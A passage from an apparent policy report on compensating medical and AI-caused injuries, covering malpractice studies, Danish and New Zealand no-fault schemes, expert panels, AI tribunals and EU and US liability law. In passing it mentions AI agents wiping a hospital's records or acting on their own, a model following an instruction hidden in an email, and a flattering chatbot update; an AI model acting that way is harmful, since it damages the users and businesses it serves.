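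The reviewers' disagreements are worth a closer look, because every estimate of a court's accuracy depends on people like them. A second team reread 318 files from two of the hospitals, and the two teams agreed about negligence in 93% of them. That sounds excellent, but nearly all the agreement concerned files in which neither team saw any. Baker's counts imply that both teams found negligence in only four files, while one team found it and the other did not in 21. Statisticians correct for agreement by luck with a measure called kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect:

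*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Two teams that each picked 14 or 15 of the 318 files at random would agree on about 91% of them. The actual teams agreed on 93.4%, so kappa is (0.934 − 0.913) ÷ (1 − 0.913), or 0.24, the low figure that Brennan and colleagues reported. The second team found about as many negligent injuries as the first, but largely in different patients. The study therefore gives a decent estimate of how common negligence is, but it is a poor guide to whether any one patient suffered it.

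The share of New Yorkers injured by medical negligence who filed claims was probably even lower than the 5% assumed for the hypothetical Forum A. Careless hospitals therefore had little to fear from the courts, however accurate the courts' decisions were.

### What insurers and juries did with the claims

Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006), in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, started from claims instead of injuries, drawing a random sample of 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. Doctors from the relevant specialties, some still in their final years of training, spent an average of 1.6 hours reviewing the insurer's papers and medical records for each claim. They judged whether the patient had been injured and whether medical error had more likely than not caused the injury. Error here means choosing a wrong plan or failing to carry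 out a right one, which is close to negligence but not identical.

The reviewers found an injury due to error in 889 claims, an injury without error in 515, and no injury in 37.

| Reviewers' judgement | Paid out of court | Won at trial | Paid overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error caused the injury | 614 of 798 (77%) | 39 of 91 (43%) | 653 of 889 (73%) |
| Injury without error | 134 of 398 (34%) | 11 of 117 (9%) | 145 of 515 (28%) |

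When claims without injury are included, the outcome matched the reviewers' judgement 73% of the time. The mismatches mostly hurt patients: 16% of all claims involved an error but were not paid, while about 10% were paid without one. Payments for claims without an error were also smaller, averaging $313,205 against $521,560 for claims with one.

Patients with valid claims fared worse at trial than in settlements, but this doesn't prove that juries judge badly, because insurers tend to settle the clear cases and leave juries with the hard ones. The verdicts do count against the idea that juries award money out of sympathy. Of the 63 verdicts that contradicted the reviewers, 52 went against patients whose claims the reviewers thought valid.

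An older study, published by Taragin, Willett and colleagues in 1992, supports the same conclusion. It examined 8,231 closed cases from a doctor-owned insurer in New Jersey. Juries awarded money in only 42% of the cases where the insurer judged the care indefensible, and in 21% of those where it judged the care defensible. The severity of the injury affected the amount awarded but not the patient's chance of winning at trial. The insurer paid 91% of all the claims it judged indefensible, but that figure partly reflects its own decisions, because it used these assessments to choose which claims to settle.

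Both studies have biases. The insurer's assessors in New Jersey judged claims before they could know the outcome, but they were fellow doctors and may have been lenient. Studdert's reviewers knew how each claim had ended. If that influenced them, the 73% rate of agreement with the outcome would be too high. They agreed with one another more than the Harvard reviewers did, with a kappa of 0.63 for error, but kappa ranged from 0.80 for surgery to 0.42 for missed or delayed diagnosis. Much of medical AI helps with diagnosis, so fault is likely to be hardest to judge where doctors use AI most.

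The strongest criticism of the courts from these figures is that they are slow and expensive. The average claim closed five years after the injury, and one in three took six years or more. The insurers spent about $449 million on the sampled claims, of which $376 million was compensation. Studdert and colleagues assumed that the patients' lawyers took 35% of the compensation, which left patients with about $245 million. Adding the cost of the defence, they calculated that lawyers' fees, experts and other overhead came to 54 cents for every dollar of compensation. Removing weak claims would save little, since 78% of the overhead was spent on claims in which there had been an error.

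### A claim in New Zealand

New Zealand stopped requiring injured people to prove fault in 1974. The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), a government agency, pays for accidental injuries, and in return injured people give up the right to sue for damages. For years, though, patients with medical injuries had to show either medical error, which meant negligence, or medical mishap, which meant a rare and severe consequence of proper treatment. Legislators removed that test in 2005. *Administrative Compensation for Medical Injuries* (Mello, Kachalia and Studdert, 2011) reports that they thought it damaged relations between doctors and patients, made investigations too expensive, and drew attention to individual mistakes and away from faulty systems.

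A doctor or other recognised health professional now files the claim for the patient, and need not be the one who caused the injury. Family doctors and other primary care providers file 46% of these claims and hospital staff 44%. ACC's assessors, often former nurses, decide about two-thirds of the claims in house. They usually consult an independent specialist when the case is complex or involves an alleged failure to treat the patient in time.

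To qualify for compensation, a patient must have a physical injury that resulted from treatment by a registered health professional and was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of that treatment. A surgical scar therefore doesn't qualify, but a severe allergic reaction to a surgeon's latex gloves does. Mello and colleagues use the glove example to compare countries. If the patient arrives unconscious and alone, and nobody can know of the allergy, an American court would award nothing, because latex gloves were standard and no one was careless.

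Around 2010, ACC took an average of 16 days to decide a treatment injury claim, though allegations of failure to treat took longer. It accepted 63% of claims at the first decision. Patients could appeal a refusal to a district court, but only 4% of claimants did, and 14% of those succeeded. The average payment was about US$4,450, though it has probably risen since. Patients received nothing for pain alone unless the injury caused permanent impairment, and many New Zealanders thought the payments were too low.

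ACC doesn't discipline health professionals itself. It must tell patients that they can complain to the Health and Disability Commissioner, who can arrange an apology, recommend changes or refer a professional for prosecution. ACC doesn't routinely pass claims to the Commissioner, so a doctor can help a patient claim without fear of starting a disciplinary case. But it must warn the Director-General of Health if a pattern of claims suggests that a hospital is dangerous. It also analyses its claims and sends the results to hospitals and professional bodies, along with case studies of particular injuries.

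### A claim in Denmark

Denmark's scheme dates from 1992 and pays through Patienterstatningen, the patient compensation body. Filing is free, and hospitals and doctors can file for the patient. A claims handler investigates with the help of senior doctors on standing contracts, who can search past decisions for similar cases. The regions that run the public hospitals pay the awards themselves, while private clinics must carry insurance.

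People often call the Danish scheme no-fault, but the label fits only part of it. Patienterstatningen's *Behandlingsskader Landstal 2025* (2026) sets out the main grounds for compensation:

- An experienced specialist would have acted differently, and this would probably have prevented the injury.
- Technical equipment failed.
- Another method that was just as good would have avoided the injury.
- Everybody acted correctly, but the complication was rarer and more serious than the patient should reasonably have to bear.

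The latex patient would win on the last of these grounds. Most successful claimants win on the first, the specialist rule, which requires a judgement about the quality of care. It is stricter than negligence because it compares the care with what an expert would have provided, rather than an ordinary practitioner. Of the 3,482 treatment injury claims Patienterstatningen accepted in 2025, about 71% succeeded under the specialist rule and 26% under the rule for serious complications. Faulty equipment accounted for 18 claims.

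The body received 16,621 treatment injury claims in 2025, up from 10,770 in 2021, partly because the scheme began covering dental injuries in July 2024. It accepted 25% of the claims it decided in 2025 and awarded 899 million kroner. It most often refused claims because the treatment hadn't caused an injury the law recognises.

Styrelsen for Patientklager's annual report, *Årsberetning 2025* (2026), describes the board that hears appeals from dissatisfied patients, regions and insurers. A judge chairs each panel, and the other nine members include two medical experts and nominees of lawyers, health authorities, insurers, patients, consumers and disabled people. The panel decides cases entirely from written documents, and the parties don't attend. Since July 2024 the board's staff have been able to decide clear cases themselves, and in 2025 they decided 51% of all cases. Appeals took an average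 of 7.2 months, against a political target of six.

The board changed 11% of the decisions it reviewed in 2025, 152 in the patient's favour and 140 against, so an appeal is risky for a patient who has already won something. The board's decisions can then be challenged in Denmark's general courts, which gave 48 judgments on them in 2025 and altered 13, or 27%.

These reversal rates are a weaker measure of accuracy than Studdert's. Only people who disagree with a decision challenge it, and the board reopens some cases when new evidence favours the patient, so those cases never reach judgment. A scheme in which 25% of claims succeed could be refusing thousands of valid ones with little sign of it in the appeals. To find out, independent doctors would have to reread a random sample of Danish files without knowing the result.

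Without a fault requirement, the parties can still dispute what caused an injury. In one Danish case, a cat bite on a patient's hand became infected, surgeons operated, and the patient developed complex regional pain syndrome, a rare chronic condition. Patienterstatningen and the appeals board refused compensation because they thought the bite was a more likely cause than the treatment. Two courts upheld the refusal, but the Supreme Court reversed it in September 2025. The judges found causation because the bite and the necessary treatment had both been needed to produce the condition. A majority also held that the complication was serious and rare enough to qualify for compensation.

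Unlike the Tesla jury, the Danish judges did not have to divide blame, but a claim about a cat bite still required expert advice and a ruling from the country's highest court.

### What the boards buy with less money

Mello and colleagues collected comparable figures for about 2010. The last two rows of the table multiply their numbers together, so they are rough.

| | United States | Denmark | New Zealand |
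|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per million people a year | 200 | 1,330 | 2,000 |
| Share that succeeded initially | 56% | 34% | 63% |
| Average payment | $323,816 | $40,000 | $4,450 |
| Average time from filing to decision | 3 years | 7 months | 16 days |
| People paid per million | 112 | 452 | 1,260 |
| Total paid per million people | $36 million | $18 million | $5.6 million |

Adjusted for population, New Zealand compensated about 11 times as many people as the United States with less than a sixth of the money. This comparison somewhat overstates New Zealand's advantage, because the American success rate comes from Studdert's sample, in which severe injuries were unusually common. New Zealanders and Danes also already have public health care and more generous benefits than Americans, so an American board that paid New Zealand's sums would leave many patients unable to afford treatment.

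Mello and colleagues also compare overhead of 17% in Denmark with 54% in the United States. This overstates the gap if, as they explain, the Danish figure is a share of the scheme's total cost, since the American figure is a share of compensation. On the same basis, the American figure is about 46%, which is still far higher. Lower overhead is a more convincing advantage than the low awards, because it leaves only lawyers and expert witnesses worse off.

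A central board can also see patterns that a court can't. American claims are scattered across hundreds of insurers that seldom share data, whereas Patienterstatningen has data on claims from all of Denmark. It gives outside researchers access under agreements, sends hospitals findings and comparisons with their peers, and encourages them to investigate the causes of serious injuries. Administrators told Mello and colleagues that they could do more with the data. The available data can't show whether this learning has made Danish or New Zealand patients safer than Americans.

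### Michigan's early offers

The United States still handles most medical injuries through lawsuits, though it has narrow no-fault funds for some, such as vaccine injuries. Some American hospitals have tried to resolve claims as quickly as a compensation board would, without a change in the law. The best-known example is the University of Michigan Health System, which in 2001 began investigating injuries itself, telling patients what it found, and offering money when it concluded that its care was at fault.

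In a 2010 paper in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared liability claims at the University of Michigan Health System before and after it began disclosing medical errors to patients and offering compensation when it was at fault. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95, and the monthly cost of liability fell by 59%.

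Those are large changes, but the study can't show that the programme caused them, because it had no comparison group of hospitals and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in its later years. Richard Boothman, who ran the programme, also co-wrote the study. The health system in the study employed its doctors and insured itself, so it could admit fault on their behalf, which many hospitals can't do. The safest conclusion is that admitting mistakes did not bring the flood of claims that hospital lawyers had long feared.

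The figures don't show whether the offers were fair either. A hospital that investigates itself holds the evidence, and a patient who accepts quickly may never learn what a court would have awarded. An AI company could copy the programme now and would have the same advantage over its users.

### Does AI strengthen the case for no-fault?

In *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) argue for no-fault compensation, at least for harm involving software that advises doctors. Hospitals will adopt such software once it makes fewer errors than clinicians, even if it is imperfect, so some patients will be harmed even when nobody was careless in building, buying or using it. One system at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London read eye scans with 94% accuracy, as good as experts or better. If it read all 5,000 scans the hospital performs each week, it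 would be wrong about roughly 300, though many of those errors would be harmless or easy to catch.

The main example is a junior doctor in a busy emergency department. The hospital has told her that its software diagnoses chest pain better than the average heart specialist. The software gives a 76% chance of one condition, which fits the symptoms, and she starts the treatment. The patient turns out to have a much less likely condition for which that treatment is dangerous. A specialist might have got it right, so she could be found negligent under ordinary principles. But research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily, shows that people under time pressure are especially likely to defer to a system they trust, and here the hospital created both the pressure and the trust.

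A patient who instead sues the hospital or the developer must find out whether the error came from the patient's data, the training data or the model itself. Holm and colleagues describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. These patients had done well in the historical records, but only because hospitals had routinely sent them to intensive care. People could trace that mistake because it made no medical sense. A modern neural network may offer no such clue, since even its designers can't put its reasoning into words. Under New Zealand's test, the patient would not have to trace the error and would need to show only that the injury was not an ordinary consequence of treatment.

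This is a good argument for paying patients without proof of fault, but it fits some schemes better than others. Under Denmark's specialist rule, a patient whose tumour an AI missed would have to show that an experienced specialist would have caught it. As AI improves, a larger share of its misses will be tumours that no specialist would have caught either. The patient could try the equipment rule, but it is unclear whether a system that performs as designed and is wrong 6% of the time has failed. The fourth rule, for rare and serious complications, might offer the best chance of compensation. Danish law would probably need a new test for AI before doctors came to rely on AI for most diagnoses.

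The argument also doesn't extend to AI that patients use directly. Holm and colleagues exclude it, and New Zealand's treatment injury rule requires a registered health professional. Neither Scott Winters's embolism nor the poisoning of the man who ate sodium bromide would count as a treatment injury, because no professional gave the advice. A country that wanted to cover such people would have to decide which conversations with a chatbot are health care.

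Britain is still debating the older route of claims in court. *Law on AI must be changed to protect injured people* (2026), from the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL), calls for new law so that patients can pursue compensation when faulty AI injures them. APIL's members would earn fees from such claims, but it may still be right about the gap in the law.

The main objection to no-fault schemes, apart from cost, is that people may take less care if they don't have to pay for their mistakes. This objection looks weak for doctors. Mello and colleagues found little evidence that American malpractice law makes care safer, and perhaps only 2% of negligent injuries lead to a claim, so the threat of one is small. Doctors also have other reasons to be careful, including professional discipline, their reputations and seeing the patients they injure.

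An AI developer faces fewer of those pressures. It never meets the patient, has no licence to lose and may sell the same model to hundreds of hospitals, so a flaw that injures one patient in each adds up to a large total cost. Such a company is much more likely than a single surgeon to change its behaviour if it has to pay for the injuries. New Zealand's scheme would not charge it, because workers' levies and general taxation fund compensation for treatment injuries. ACC's duty to report dangerous patterns concerns hospitals and professionals, so the developer would have to learn of a flaw in its software some other way.

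A government could answer the objection by paying patients first and recovering the money from the developer afterwards. This would reopen the question of fault, unless the developer had to pay regardless of fault. But the dispute would be between the company and a public body, which could hold the claims from every hospital that used the model and hire its own engineers. Patients would not have to wait five years for the dispute to be decided.

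## Bringing expertise into the courts: neutral experts, specialist judges and a proposed AI tribunal

A public body pursuing a developer could hire its own engineers, and courts can hire neutral experts. Without neutral experts, a judge or jury has to choose between witnesses whom the two sides picked and paid. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) quotes an older complaint that "a Ph.D. can be found to swear to almost any 'expert' proposition". Partly for that reason, Scherer trusts courts to establish what happened in one case but not to judge how safe a technology is overall. American judges have had to make something close to that broader judgment at least once, about silicone breast implants.

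### The breast implant panel

In December 1991 a San Francisco jury awarded Mariann Hopkins $7.3 million against Dow Corning, a leading maker of silicone gel implants. She blamed the implants for her connective tissue disease, one of a group of illnesses, such as lupus, in which the immune system often attacks the body's own tissues. The following spring the US Food and Drug Administration restricted the implants because the manufacturers had not proved them safe. The agency had not found them dangerous, but thousands of women sued. A judicial panel sent the federal cases to one judge, Sam Pointer, in Birmingham, Alabama. In 1994 the manufacturers agreed to a settlement of about $4.25 billion.

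The first large study of the question came out that June. Doctors at the Mayo Clinic compared 749 women who had implants with 1,498 women of the same age from the same area. They found connective tissue disease in five of the first group and ten of the second, which is the same rate. With so few cases, the study could not rule out a near-tripling of the risk, but it did not support the claims behind the settlement. The settlement collapsed because more than 400,000 women registered and the fund could not pay them what it had promised. Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in May 1995.

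Pointer still had thousands of cases, and in 1996 he decided to appoint his own experts, as Federal Rule of Evidence 706 allows. Brookings' *How to improve technical expertise for judges in AI-related litigation* lists the rule's safeguards: experts must tell all parties their findings, and any party may question them under oath before trial, call them as witnesses and cross-examine them. Pointer first set up a committee to find scientists without ties to the litigation, and the lawyers could comment on its candidates. He then appointed an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist.

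He asked them whether the existing research gave a reliable basis for concluding that implants cause or worsen connective tissue disease, and how far other respected scientists could legitimately dispute their answers. The second question is useful because a juror who hears one expert on each side can't tell whether the field is evenly split or one of the experts is a lone dissenter.

The panel took two years. Lawyers supplied studies, and each side's experts presented their case to the panel at a hearing. In its report, released in early December 1998, the panel found no link between implants and the diseases the women alleged. The lawyers then questioned the panel's four scientists on video, so that judges across the country could play the recordings at trials instead of summoning them for each one. The plaintiffs' lawyers attacked one member for his dealings with Bristol-Myers Squibb,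 whose subsidiary had made implants, but Pointer declined to throw out the report.

The report by Pointer's panel had a limited effect because it came so late. Dow Corning had agreed in July 1998 to pay $3.2 billion under its bankruptcy plan, and other manufacturers were already paying claims under a revised settlement. The report mainly affected the remaining cases, since few lawyers would finance a trial over a disease when the court's own experts would testify against their case. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, reached the same conclusion as the panel. Robert Jones, a judge in Oregon, had moved much faster. In 1996 he appointed four technical advisers, heard the parties' experts with their help, and within months excluded the plaintiffs' evidence that implants caused disease throughout the body. He postponed the effect of his ruling until Pointer's panel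 had reported.

A panel answers only the questions a judge puts to it. Many women had suffered ruptures or painful hardening around the implant, and these injuries were real whether or not implants caused immune disease. Regulators have since linked implants, mainly those with a textured surface, to a rare lymphoma that was not among the diseases at issue. Later research supports the panel's findings on the alleged diseases, but those findings do not show that implants are safe.

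Ethan Schulman, the judge coordinating the California suits against OpenAI, could copy Pointer's method and ask a panel whether long conversations with a chatbot raise the risk of suicide or psychosis in vulnerable users. Lawyers call this general causation, meaning whether a product can cause a kind of harm. A good answer would spare dozens of juries from hearing experts argue over the same question, but it would not settle specific causation, which in Adam Raine's case means whether ChatGPT contributed to his death.

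The task would be harder than Pointer's for two reasons. His panel could read published studies of a product that changed fairly little, whereas a panel on AI would need a court order to see the developers' data. Neutral members would also be scarce, because many of the people who understand the largest models work or have worked for the companies that build them, or take research money from them. The objection Pointer faced over one panel member would probably apply to half the candidates for an AI panel.

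### What specialist patent judges achieved

Neutral experts educate one judge about one dispute. Congress tried something more permanent for patents by sending similar cases to the same judges, so that they could learn from each case. In 1982 it created the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears nearly all patent appeals. In 2011 it added the Patent Pilot Program, a ten-year experiment in fourteen trial courts. Judges there could volunteer for patent cases, and a judge who had not volunteered could pass a patent case to one who had.

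The sponsors expected fewer mistakes. Lamar Smith, then a congressman from Texas, explained the theory in a 2006 debate quoted by the legal journalist Ryan Davis: "Practice makes perfect, or at least better." MLex, a news service that covers regulation, reports that more than 100 pilot judges handled thousands of cases over the following decade, and that their cases were more likely to settle than others.

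The Federal Judicial Center's *Patent Pilot Program* (2016), the official halfway evaluation, found no sign that the judges who volunteered for the pilot made better decisions. Parties appealed their rulings as often as other judges' rulings, and the appeals court tended to affirm both. Davis reports that this evaluation and a second in 2019 found that pilot judges were somewhat quicker, but that the appeals court upheld patent decisions at an "overwhelming" rate whether or not a pilot judge had made them. If nearly all rulings survive appeal, specialists have little room to do better by this measure.

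Even the modest gains are hard to attribute to specialization. The Eastern District of Texas had more patent cases, more cases before volunteer judges and more settlements than any other pilot court, so the programme-wide figures may reflect practices there more than the value of experience. Judges who could decline cases also had good reason to decline the tedious ones, so the cases before volunteer judges probably differed from the others from the start.

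Reversal on appeal is also a limited measure of accuracy, though it is probably the best available. *Specialized Trial Courts in Patent Litigation*, Semet's study of cases filed from 2011 to 2016, uses it too. The measure counts a ruling as correct when the Federal Circuit agrees with it, so a trial judge who shares that court's leanings will score well even where those leanings are mistaken. Doctors have independently reviewed the files of malpractice claims, but no study of patent courts has had outsiders review case files on a scale close to that.

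The Federal Circuit did lean towards patent holders. The economist Adam Jaffe, reviewing the patent system in 2000, reported that before 1980 appeals courts upheld 62% of rulings that a patent was valid and infringed, compared with 90% between 1982 and 1990. Appeals judges overturned 12% of rulings against patent holders in the first period and 28% in the second. The shift suggests how quickly one specialist court can move a whole field of law towards one class of litigant, though it doesn't prove that the new court was wrong, because Congress had wanted stronger and more uniform patents and the mix of cases may also have changed. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006) and *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected rules that the Federal Circuit had applied too rigidly, to the benefit of patent holders.

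Another problem arose when plaintiffs could choose their specialist judge. In 2015 they filed more than 40% of the country's new patent cases in the Eastern District of Texas, where one judge, Rodney Gilstrap, received over 1,600 of them. Daniel Klerman and Greg Reilly argued in *Forum Selling* (2016) that judges in that district had shaped their procedures to attract patent plaintiffs. In 2017 the Supreme Court limited where patent plaintiffs could sue, and many then began filing with a single judge in Waco, Texas.

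An AI court would have this problem in a different form. The same few developers would appear before it every month, while each injured person would appear once. The legal scholar Marc Galanter showed in 1974 that such "repeat players" have an edge because they can settle cases likely to set a bad precedent for them and fight those likely to set a good one. The organisations behind many of the chatbot suits are repeat players too, but they can't take every claim.

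### What reformers propose for AI

In *Law at the speed of innovation*, Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, makes the case for an AI tribunal, arguing that generalist judges with crowded dockets can't study every new technology that comes before them. The article's main precedent is the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, created in 1970, which rules on disputes between the US Labor Department and employers accused of breaking safety rules. Dominguez Braswell concedes that AI may be too broad for a body like that and sketches two lighter versions. In one, the tribunal decides private disputes when both sides consent. In the other, an ordinary court sends the tribunal a technical question and gets a nonbinding answer.

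Requiring both sides' consent would severely limit the tribunal's caseload. A bereaved parent with a sympathetic case has good reason to prefer a jury, while a developer with a strong technical defence has good reason to avoid one, so both would agree to the tribunal mostly when both want speed. Business customers in disputes over faulty coding agents are plausible users. If companies obtained consent in advance through their terms of service, the tribunal would differ little from compulsory arbitration.

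The question-answering version is more promising. A court could ask whether a given version of a model followed an instruction hidden in an email or misread it, and publish the answer for use in every later case about that version. Developers could also learn from the answer, which they can't do from a bare verdict. The difficulty is separating the technical question from the legal one, which Brookings doubts is always possible. In the Tesla Autopilot trial, what the car's sensors had detected was a question for engineers, but how much the car should have done to keep its driver attentive was partly a judgement about what people owe one another.

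Others would keep the existing courts but change the jury. The Regulatory Review's *Use Specialized Juries in AI Litigation*, by the law professor Kevin Frazier, starts from a 1980 ruling by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia. The court held that a party may be denied a jury in a case of "extraordinary complexity", because a fair trial requires a decision-maker who can understand the evidence. It named three signs of such complexity: the size of the case, the conceptual difficulty of the issues, and the difficulty of separating them. Frazier thinks AI suits will usually show all three.

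Frazier proposes "blue ribbon" juries of people with relevant knowledge. In 1394 cooks and fishmongers tried a man accused of selling bad food, and in 1663 booksellers and printers heard a libel case. Since 1987 Delaware has let its state judges order special juries in complex civil cases. But the Third Circuit's reasoning leads to trial by a judge, not by an expert jury, so Frazier needs a further argument for expert juries. Jurors drawn from a trade also know its customs and may mistake them for reasonable care. Machine learning engineers would follow the evidence about a chatbot's training better than ordinary jurors would, but they might also consider it normal to release a model after a week of testing.

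Training is the cheapest proposal. Brookings recommends tutorials, in which experts teach a judge the technology separately from arguments over particular motions, and suggests trying them in appeals courts, where judges and their clerks now sometimes do their own research. It also supports technical advisers, who guide a judge during a case. Advisers usually don't testify, so the parties may never get to challenge their advice. Brookings would therefore limit the case material advisers see and have the two sides agree on a joint list of candidates. For accuracy alone, an appointed expert who faces cross-examination looks safer than an adviser who doesn't, but takes more time.

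None of these ideas touches the period before anyone is hurt. Scherer's plan does, by joining a new agency to the existing courts. The agency would employ AI specialists and certify systems as safe, but it could not ban the rest. It would work like this:

1. A developer tests its system in a closed environment under the agency's rules and hands over the results, the complete source code and anything else that bears on safety. The agency then runs its own tests.
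2. If the system passes, someone injured by it has to prove negligence.
3. If the developer never sought certification or failed, it is strictly liable. Every company in the chain of supply is also liable for the whole loss, and they must sort out the shares among themselves.
4. Where the parties dispute whether a certified system had been altered, a judge decides before trial at what point it stopped matching the certified version. Companies responsible for the system from that point on lose their protection.
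5. If the companies behind a certified system can't pay a successful claimant, a public fund does.

The plan penalizes developers who refuse scrutiny, and it gives the agency a file on the product before any lawsuit begins. It fits a broader pattern of offering protection from liability in return for audits and disclosure, which *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the lobby group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the "carrot". Scherer offers partial protection, which is wiser than full immunity because a certifier can miss a danger, and the threat of a negligence suit gives the developer a reason to keep looking for dangers after certification.

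Scherer wrote his plan in 2016, when products changed slowly enough for a certificate to stay meaningful. A chatbot that its developer updates every few weeks would need either constant recertification or a lenient fast track, which might approve changes like the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 with little scrutiny. To promote learning, the plan also requires the agency to publish a report like those of aviation accident investigators whenever a negligence suit over a certified design succeeds. Since most strong claims settle, a developer could avoid the report by paying.

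### Which designs fit the US Constitution

Two parts of the US Constitution limit how far Congress can move AI claims out of the ordinary courts. Article III reserves federal judicial power for judges with life tenure. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in federal civil suits of the kind that English courts once tried before juries, including negligence claims for damages. In *Granfinanciera v. Nordberg* (1989), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't avoid the amendment by relabeling an old claim and assigning it to a specialist forum.

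In *Crowell v. Benson* (1932), a federal official had awarded compensation to an injured maritime worker under a no-fault statute, and the employer objected that only a court could do so. The Supreme Court held that Congress could let the official find ordinary facts, such as how the injury happened and how bad it was, as long as courts could review questions of law. But a judge had to decide afresh the facts on which the official's authority depended, including whether the man worked for that employer. *Crowell* is a weaker precedent for AI than it looks, because maritime cases have never carried a right to a jury.

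*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) limits the use of agency tribunals. The Securities and Exchange Commission had used an in-house judge to fine George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, and his firm $300,000 for misleading investors. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that he was entitled to a jury because the charge closely resembled the old claim of fraud and the fine was meant to punish. The majority distinguished *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which had approved fines imposed through the commission that Dominguez Braswell takes as a model. It reasoned that workplace safety rules were new technical standards with no counterpart in the older law.

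| Design | Who decides the facts | Would it survive in the federal system? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained judges, advisers or court-appointed experts | Judge or jury | Yes |
| Specialist judges inside the federal courts | Judge or jury | Yes |
| Tribunal that answers a court's technical questions | Judge or jury | Yes, if the answer doesn't bind them |
| Tribunal by consent | Tribunal | Yes, if the consent is real |
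| Scherer's agency joined to the courts | Judge or jury | Very probably |
| Jury of experts | Jury | Doubtful |
| Agency fines for breaking new technical AI rules | Agency | Probably, if the rules don't resemble fraud or negligence |
| No-fault fund created by statute | Board or official | Probably, if the public pays or claimants can opt out |
| Compulsory tribunal for negligence and product claims | Tribunal | Almost certainly not |

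The consent row has firm legal support, since federal magistrate judges, who lack life tenure, already try civil cases when both parties agree. The non-binding answer does too, because in 1920 the Supreme Court let a judge appoint an auditor to report on complicated accounts and allowed the jury to hear the report as evidence. Expert juries have weaker support. Federal law requires courts to draw jurors at random from a fair cross-section of the community, and the federal appeals court in San Francisco rejected a complexity exception a year before the Third Circuit accepted one. As Frazier admits, few courts have followed the Third Circuit.

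The vaccine injury programme is a working precedent for no-fault funds. Special masters decide claims against the government, and a dissatisfied claimant may still go to court. A scheme that made a private company pay and barred victims from suing would be more vulnerable to constitutional challenge. States have more freedom because the Seventh Amendment doesn't bind them, although most state constitutions have their own jury protections. A state could set up a tribunal for small AI claims, with a right to a fresh trial before a jury, without waiting for Congress.

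### Changing the rules of proof instead

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive leaves cases with each country's ordinary courts, without creating a new forum. It applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes producers strictly liable for defects in it. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of personal data files. Manufacturers are also liable for defects introduced by updates they control, which partly addresses the problem that AI systems change after sale.

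The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But someone who can show that a claim is plausible may ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, in a form that a layperson can follow if necessary. American plaintiffs have had broader rights through discovery for decades, whereas many European ones have had almost nothing. The directive then goes further than US law by telling judges when to presume that the product was defective:

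- The defendant failed to disclose evidence that the court had ordered it to hand over.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If the defect is established and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the judge also presumes the causal link. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or the causal link is likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

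The first presumption deals with missing files better than American practice. Under the federal rules, a US judge can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic data was unfavourable only after finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of it. Intent is very hard to prove against a company that says it was merely clumsy, as Tesla did. In a European court, the reason a company failed to produce the data would matter much less. The complexity rule is more worrying. Almost any dispute about a neural network is technically complex, so the rule will save valid claims that would otherwise fail for lack of proof, but it will also make some careful producers pay for harm they did not cause. The balance between these effects will depend on how readily national judges accept rebuttals, and nobody has any data yet.

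The directive may also not cover the kind of cases now common in American courts. According to its preamble, information is not a product. A chatbot company will argue that bad medical advice is information, and the claimant will reply that the software that generated it was defective. Judge Conway distinguished between an app and its words in the *Garcia* case, and the EU's top court will probably have to do the same. Other developers will at least hear about its ruling, because member states must publish final judgments from their appeal and supreme courts in an accessible electronic form.

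A companion measure, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people whose claims depend on fault, such as those unfairly rejected by a hiring system. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume a link between a company's carelessness and what its system did. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with such claims must now rely on each country's own law.

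The political debate in the US is about liability rather than proof, and the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But legal experts interviewed by Bloomberg say existing law may not cover an AI agent acting on its own. The main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, and it is unclear whether the developer or the business using the agent should be held responsible.

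Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft on 7 October 2026 to fill that gap, called the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Targeted News Service). Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. This is strict liability, and it would remove the most expensive question to answer, which is whether the developer was careless. For example, a hospital whose records an AI agent had wiped would not have to show which training decision was at fault.

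Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, propose a narrower bill that would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Courts would again have to decide whether a developer had taken enough care, relying mainly on rival experts and the developer's internal files. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, defends a strict rule in its own model bill on the ground that "Victims can't prove what they can't see". It adds that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms that can't test or repair the underlying model.

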